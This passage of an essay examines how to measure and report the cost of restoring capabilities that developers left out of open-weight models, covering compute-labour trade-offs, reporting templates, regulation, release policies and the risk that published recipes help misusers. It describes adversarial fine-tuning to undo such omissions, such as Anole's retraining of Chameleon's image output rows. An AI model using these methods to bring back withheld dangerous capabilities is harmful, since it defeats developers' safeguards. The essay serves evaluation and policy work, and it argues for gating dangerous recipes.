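It is harder to say how much compute can replace an hour of skilled work. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models the output of AI research as compute and labour, each raised to a power and then multiplied together, on the reasoning that computers produce nothing until people put them to work. In that model, adding compute always increases output unless there is no labour, in which case output is zero.

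Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general model with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the bottleneck model, and above 1 they replace each other easily. A value of 0.5, with equal weight on both inputs, gives

output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L),

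where K is compute and L is labour. Ten units of each produce an output of 10. Doubling the compute raises it to 13.3, and unlimited compute raises it only to 20.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs, its ratio of research compute to staff is proportional to (wage / price of compute)^σ. One version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which means that if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee. A second version accounted for the growth of the leading models, which makes each realistic experiment more expensive, and gave a σ of −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the same doubling would leave compute per employee roughly unchanged.

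Both estimates come from the same 27 observations. The data is also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If a decade of company spending can't show whether compute replaces researchers, what one group spent restoring a capability can't show how much skill another group could replace with compute.

### Testing one input at a time

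A restorer can look for the bottleneck by changing one input at a time and measuring the gain. Suppose the handwriting team has 2,000 pairs and 40 GPU-hours, enough for ten passes. Its data is worth about 9,200 pairs used once, according to the formula with R at 4. Doubling the compute raises that to 9,900, a gain of 8%. Data is the bottleneck, because doubling the pairs instead raises it to 14,100, a gain of 54%, even though the same 40 GPU-hours then allow only five passes.

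The extra compute costs $60 and the extra pairs cost $30,000, so compute adds far more per dollar. But no amount of compute can make 2,000 pairs worth more than 10,000, which is half of what the team needs, so the team will have to buy more pairs however cheap processors become.

The Anole team ran this kind of test when it added images, and it saw little improvement. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a clearer example. It fixed the data at 200 million tokens and let everything else grow. Extra passes over the data lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model at first and then raised it. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With ordinary training methods, neither more passes nor a larger model could make up for the missing text.

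When Dhoka and colleagues repaired pruned models, using 4.48 million training tokens instead of 1 million raised the average score by only 0.02 to 0.04. Three of the four models lost more than that from training the wrong part of the network, so for their average scores, knowing what to train mattered more than having over four times the compute. The extra tokens raised mathematics scores much more, by 0.08 to 0.20, so whether compute or know-how is the bottleneck can depend on which ability the restorer measures.

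Repeated runs are needed to tell small gains from random variation. When Dhoka and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of up to 0.022, as large as some of the gains from extra tokens.

The test can also miss a bottleneck. Suppose the bottleneck model holds exactly and the handwriting team has 20 GPU-hours and 10,000 pairs, half of what it needs of each. Doubling either one alone brings no gain, so the team might conclude that neither matters, even though doubling both would complete the restoration. When changing any one input brings little gain, the restorer should try changing two together.

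Skill can change how much a team gets from its other inputs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero, reduced the harm from repeated data by about 70%. A team that didn't know this might see its model get worse with extra passes over the data and decide it needed more data, when stronger weight decay would have let it use the data it had.

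Restorers can't find out that an input is the bottleneck unless they try changing it. The starting model is easy to overlook because they don't pay for its original training. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) studies the fine-tuning of models that search for relevant text. According to one of its fitted formulas, moving to a larger pretrained model used fine-tuning compute about 1.5 times as efficiently as adding new examples. The Anole team also gained more from using the larger Chameleon model than from adding pictures.

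Some inputs can't be doubled for a test at any price. For example, only a few dozen people may be able to read a particular script, and training another takes years. The restorer can instead train on half of the existing pairs and measure how much performance falls. A large drop suggests that more pairs would help, although additional pairs will usually add less than the earlier ones did.

### The price depends on who pays

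An archive that already holds 20,000 transcribed passages could restore the model's ability to read the handwriting for $540, the same as restoring image output. A group without transcriptions could have another model that reads the script write them, if it has access to one. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a cost of one to two cents a pair, so 20,000 pairs would cost between $200 and $390, though checking them would cost more.

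Anyone giving a price for data therefore needs to state who the buyer is. *Human or Synthetic?* handles this by calling its figure for human-made pairs a replication cost, which is what somebody would plausibly pay to commission similar data now. Its human data came from several sources with very different histories, including a set of existing Reddit posts.

Time can matter more than money. Ten transcribers working 40 hours a week would need twelve and a half weeks to produce the pairs, while eight processors would finish the training in five hours. Fifty transcribers would produce the pairs in two and a half weeks for the same $300,000, if the team could find that many. If the deadline were next month, only the group of fifty would finish in time.

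In the EU cybersecurity agency's draft method for rating attacks on smartcards, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (ENISA, 2025), the usefulness of an attack depends on how long it takes. An attack that takes a week to extract a lost card's own keys is useless if the issuer deactivates them within days, but an attack that takes a year may still be useful if it extracts keys that the whole system shares.

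The method also separates the effort of working out and demonstrating an attack from the effort of repeating it with instructions. If the first attacker extracts a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack scores zero. A restored model posted online is similar, because later users only have to download it. ENISA notes that full sharing is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. A company that restores a capability to sell it might also keep the weights private, and the next group would then have to pay for its own restoration.

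### One dollar figure or a table of quantities?

A single dollar figure makes restorations easy to rank and lets a developer set a threshold for publishing. It is also easy to quote, and readers who get only a table of the three costs may add them up themselves using less accurate prices.

However, the order can depend entirely on the prices. Suppose one recipe needs 400 GPU-hours and 1,000 pairs, and another needs 40 GPU-hours and 2,000 pairs (invented numbers). At $15 a pair, the first costs about $15,600 and the second about $30,100. At one cent a pair, they cost $606 and $80. The ranking reverses at about 54 cents a pair. A reader who has only the totals can't tell that the ranking would reverse, or work out new totals when prices change.

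A table of quantities and their prices keeps this information but doesn't by itself rank the recipes. If one recipe uses less of every input, it is cheaper. Otherwise the reader has to choose prices, and two readers may reach opposite conclusions from the same table. A rule such as "publish if restoration is hard enough" also requires someone to decide how much of each input is enough.

The smartcard method offers a compromise by adding up points instead of dollars. An attack that takes an expert over a month with specialised equipment scores 13. Repeating the attack adds 9 if a less skilled person does it within a day using the same class of equipment. The total of 22 falls in the second of four resistance bands, and the top band starts at 31. But if any one requirement is "not practical", the card goes into the top band regardless of its total.

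The points have their own weaknesses. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds five points to the first phase, as does needing more than a month, but nothing in the arithmetic justifies weighting them equally. The method also adds the scores for the first-time and repeat phases together, following the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). An attack that scores 22 the first time and zero afterwards therefore gets the same rating as the one above, although it is much worse for the card's issuer once the first attacker shares the result. A developer who withholds part of a model faces the same problem, so a score for restorations should keep the two phases separate.

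The table is the better basic record because readers can calculate a dollar total from it but can't recover the quantities from the total. Comparing the cost with a threshold also requires more than one total. A developer with a limit of $100,000 would conclude from the $300,540 total that the handwriting capability was too expensive to restore, but an archive that already had transcriptions could restore it for $540 and put the result online.

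## What should a restoration-cost report contain?

A table of quantities and prices needs a standard set of entries, or each restorer will report whatever is easiest to count. Conferences and regulators already ask for some figures on the work that goes into a model, mainly the amount of compute used.

### What existing rules ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist with each paper. In an older version, it asked for "the total amount of compute and the type of resources used". In the current guide, *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, it also asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the paper reports, for example in preliminary or failed experiments. Authors can answer that it did without saying how much more. DeepSeek did roughly this when it noted that the price of V3 excluded earlier research.

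The guide asks researchers who introduce a new dataset or model how they made their results reproducible. This question concerns access to the data, not its price, and the guide doesn't ask how many hours the researchers worked. There is little evidence on compliance. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty papers from a 2018 conference, so their results can't show how authors respond to the current questions.

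The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute to help decide which models fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The main threshold is 10²³ operations, although the Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports. Providers must count all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. That includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which many published training costs leave out. But failed runs don't seem to count, because a run whose weights the developer discards contributes nothing to the final parameters.

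The guidelines also place a provider's duties on anyone who modifies somebody else's model using more than a third of its original training compute, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. For a model just above the main threshold, a third is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Lumina-mGPT's 5,376 GPU-hours would have come to less than a fifth of that even at the A100's top speed, and Anole's run was about 130,000 times smaller than that. Few restorers will therefore have to report anything. Those who do must document the modification and summarise the data they added, but they don't have to report the data's price or any labour.

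New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law drops the dollar threshold for compute and keeps only the count of operations, which includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The only dollar threshold left is for the developer's revenue, which must exceed $500 million (National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026) before the additional duties for large developers apply.

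If the law had set its compute threshold in dollars, the amount of compute needed to reach it would have changed with rental prices. At the H100 prices that SemiAnalysis recorded, a training run that cost $200 million in late 2023 would have cost about $85 million in March 2026, so an identical model could have fallen outside the law if it had been trained later. Counting operations avoids this problem. It also excludes data and labour, and probably failed runs, because the definition covers the computing used to train the model itself.

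### What developers check before publishing weights

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can publish the weights of a model weaker than the strongest open-weight one. A model that matches or beats that one needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can publish its weights only with documented evidence that the risk is sufficiently far below the company's red lines, the levels of risk DeepSeek has ruled out.

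A longer account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), adds that DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release in the middle tier. For each risk, the company also records severity, likelihood, uncertainty and how much the model adds to existing danger. Neither account mentions measuring what it would cost to restore a capability that DeepSeek had removed.

When DeepSeek tests a model it may publish, it leaves out the safeguards of its online service, because people who download the weights won't have them. This shows what the model can do as published. If DeepSeek had left dangerous chemistry out of the training data, the model might fall in the lowest tier for that risk even if $500 of fine-tuning could raise it to the highest. A restoration test would reveal this and show whether a safeguard keeps working after release.

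It is unclear whether the policy still applies. By 4 December the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gives no reason.

After releasing two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The paper lists three kinds of evidence: the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the models could do. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. By that standard, a developer could release a model with a dangerous capability that is cheap to restore, provided that an equally capable open model already exists. That is defensible, since a misuser could download the existing model instead.

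The company also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation made harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. A restoration cost would partly quantify this. It would also help determine whether developers can reduce dangerous specialist knowledge by choosing training data more carefully, which the company calls an unresolved problem.

One suggested intermediate stage of release is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train the model on the developer's machines. The developer can still withdraw access at this stage, and it could record the compute and data used in attempts to restore the withheld capability.

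OpenAI tested what determined users could do with its open-weight gpt-oss model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their abstract names the kinds of training tasks they used, but not the budget, number of examples or number of staff. They also looked for the highest capability they could reach, whereas a restoration test measures the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level. A developer therefore can't learn from their result what somebody with $1,000 could do.

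### A one-page template

The template below fits on one page. In a technical appendix, it wouldn't count towards NeurIPS's nine-page limit. The last column describes the first release of Anole.

| Entry | What to report | Anole, first release |
|---|---|---|
| Target and score | Capability, test and pass mark, and when the restorer chose them; scores of the published, restored and full models | Image output; pass mark unknown; GenEval scores effectively 0 for the published model, unknown for Anole and 0.39 for the full model |
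| Starting materials | Model and licence; code and tools from other people | Chameleon 7B under a research-only licence; Meta's code for running it; a proposed addition to Transformers for training it |
| Final run | Processor, GPU-hours, amount of training, parts trained | Eight A100s for about 30 minutes, or 4 GPU-hours; about 6 million image tokens, three passes; image rows of the output head |
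| Pilots and failures | GPU-hours and outcome of every other run before the first success | GPU-hours unknown; a run that trained the whole network gave striped images, but its date is unknown |
| Data | Examples by source; price paid; number examined and rejected | 5,859 images from the public LAION-5B collection, presumably free; number examined unknown |
| Person-hours | Hours of work by level of experience, with waiting time separate | Unknown; at most 24 person-weeks after Meta's release, plus any earlier preparation |
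| Stopping rule | Limits set before starting; the actual reason for stopping | Unknown |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error of the score; variation between repeated runs; entries that are estimates | Unknown |
| Repeat cost | What another group spent when it followed the recipe, or an estimate | About 4 GPU-hours ($2 to $15) if the first attempt works; person-hours unknown |

Only the rows for starting materials and the final run are complete. The Anole team could probably have filled in most of the others in an hour or two at the time, using its processor records and calendars. Filling them in gets harder every month, as Raff found when he tried to date his old attempts.

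The report should mark unknown entries "unknown", because readers can easily take a blank for zero, but giving a limit is better. At $60 an hour, the 24 person-weeks in the Anole column would cost $57,600, while one person working for one day would cost $480, so the labour cost is uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred.

The stopping rule should give a limit for each input that might run out. A team might stop when it has recovered 80% of the gap, used 200 GPU-hours, or put in 150 hours of work, whichever comes first. The rule also separates the cost of restoration from that of later improvements, such as the Anole team's runs with more images.

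An entry in the person-hours row might read "two people who had trained image generators, 30 hours each". The best evidence for the repeat cost comes from having someone outside the original team follow the instructions, since team members will fill gaps in them without noticing.

Both outsiders and developers have reasons to skew the figures. An outsider looks cleverer if the reported cost is low, and may be tempted to leave out the pilot runs. A developer that tests its own omission before a release would like the cost to be high, and can make it so by using inexperienced staff, choosing a poor method (such as the fixed learning rate in the Pythia experiment) or stopping early. The template makes such choices visible, but a reader still needs some expertise to recognise a poor method.

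### Would detailed reports help misusers?

A full report could help someone who wants to use the capability to do harm. The recipe would help them most, because they could skip the search that produced it. GPU-hours, person-hours and the number of failures would help much less, because they contain no instructions.

Some of the template's entries reveal how to restore the capability. In Chameleon's case, "image rows of the output head" describes nearly the whole method, and naming a data source tells a misuser where to look. Even the number of parameters can be a clue, since fewer than 40 million out of 7 billion would have pointed an expert towards the output head. For a dangerous capability, the restorer can leave these entries out of the public version and give the remaining figures as ranges. A developer whose limit is $100,000 can still see that a restoration costing "between $100 and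 $1,000" falls far below it.

Even a rounded total discloses that restoration is possible. Suppose that a fraudster values a capability at $2,000 and an attempt costs $1,000. If restoration is possible at all, the attempt has an 80% chance of success, but the fraudster thinks there is only an even chance that it is possible. The expected value of trying is then

0.5 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $800,

which is less than the cost. After somebody reports a success, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the expected value rises to $1,600, so the attempt becomes worthwhile. (The numbers are invented.) Separating totals from recipes therefore reduces the help to misusers without removing it.

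Not reporting a restoration can also do harm, because other developers may keep relying on an omission that no longer works, and someone who wants to misuse the model may discover that without a report. If the restorer has already posted the restored weights, the report adds very little to the danger from that model, although its recipe might still help people restore the same capability in other models.

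I would therefore decide how much to publish based on how much harm the restored capability could do. Chameleon's pictures were worse than those of generators anyone could already download, so a complete report on Anole would have done little harm. Instructions for restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens should stay out of the public version.

### What an auditor could do

The restorer could give the full report to an independent auditor and publish only the totals. NeurIPS suggested in its 2022 checklist guide that authors consider gated release of models to limit harm, and a restoration recipe can be gated in the same way. The auditor could also measure the repeat cost by following the recipe. For a restoration like Anole's, this would take a few dollars of processor time and perhaps a day or two of work.

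Developers already let outsiders test their models, and these testers could also attempt a restoration. FAR.AI, one of Thinking Machines' four testers, looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields before the release. 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of one of its V4 models from the safety organisation 安远AI (Concordia AI), which published it in November 2026. A developer that chooses the testers can choose lenient ones, so the report should state who chose them and who paid them.

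A regulator could ask for the figures directly. According to Cooley, New York's amended law requires large developers to submit summaries of certain catastrophic risk assessments, which could include a restoration cost. Neither this requirement nor an audit would cover somebody like ACoderPassBy, who rebuilt MegaTTS 3's missing encoder and had no obvious reason to involve an auditor. Amateurs can be expected to post a few totals beside the download at most.

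### Registering the budget before the attempt

Restorers could register their target, test, budget and stopping rule before they start. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance, partly so that unwelcome results don't go unreported. Registration would make it harder for restorers to change the pass mark after seeing the results, and readers would learn about attempts that never led to a paper.

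Suppose that ten teams each register a budget of 100 GPU-hours. By the deadline, three report success, after 20, 40 and 60 GPU-hours, and the other seven report nothing. Without the register, readers would see only the three successes and an average of 40 GPU-hours. With it, they know that the other seven may have used up to 700 GPU-hours between them. The average cost per success then lies between 40 GPU-hours, if those seven never started, and

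(20 + 40 + 60 + 700) / 3 ≈ 273 GPU-hours,

if they used their whole budgets and failed. The range is wide, but it's more honest than a bare 40.

A public register would also reveal which capabilities people are trying to restore. To avoid this, a team could keep its plan private and publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Any edit to the text would change the hash, so when the team later releases the plan, readers can check that it is the one registered. But a team could register ten plans this way and release only the one that worked, so the register would have to show how many plans each team had filed.

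Restorers also learn as they go, as the Anole team did, so a team should be free to change its plan as long as it dates the change and keeps the original in the record. People who are experimenting casually won't register a plan, so registration works best when a developer, funder or conference can require it.

A developer that commissions a restoration test before publishing weights can choose a budget to match the attacker it worries about, for example $10,000 for compute and data plus two experienced engineers for a month. If the testers fail, the developer can report that people with that much experience could not restore the capability within that budget. Readers can then judge whether a real attacker would have more resources or experience.
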